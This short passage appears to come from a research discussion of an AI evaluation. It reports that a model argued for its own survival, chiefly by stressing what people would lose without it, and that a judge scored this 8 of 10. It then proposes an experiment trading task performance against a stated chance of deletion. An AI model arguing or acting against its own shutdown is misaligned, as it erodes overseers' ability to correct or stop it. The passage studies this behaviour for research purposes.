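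The judge gave that conversation 8 out of 10, because the model clearly argued for its own survival but didn't deceive anyone or refuse to help. It mostly argued about what people would lose without it. A model that has learned to talk this way might still do nothing to prevent its shutdown, and the experiment did not measure how much it would give up to survive. Researchers could measure this by offering such a model a choice between a worse result on its task and a stated chance of deletion, then varying that chance until its choice changed.
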